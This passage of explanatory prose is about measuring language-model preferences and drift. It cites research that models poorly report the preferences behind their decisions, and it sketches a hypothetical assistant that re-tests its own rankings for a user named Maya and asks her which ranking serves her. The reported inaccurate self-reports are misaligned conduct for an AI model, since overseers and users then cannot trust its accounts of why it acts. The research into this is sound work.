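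Models are also poor at reporting the preferences behind their decisions, according to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues). The share-trading agents' reports matched their behaviour much better, perhaps because their context included their goals and past actions.

When the assistant checks itself in June, it should therefore repeat January's questions in the same format, because a new format could produce a difference that looks like drift. It should also present the options in both orders, since order affected the choices of every model for which Chetvergov and colleagues had enough data. If its ranking has changed only in forced choices, the change may have little effect on Maya's evenings. If its ratings and the dinners it plans have changed in the same direction, she will probably notice, and the assistant should ask her which ranking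 serves her better.
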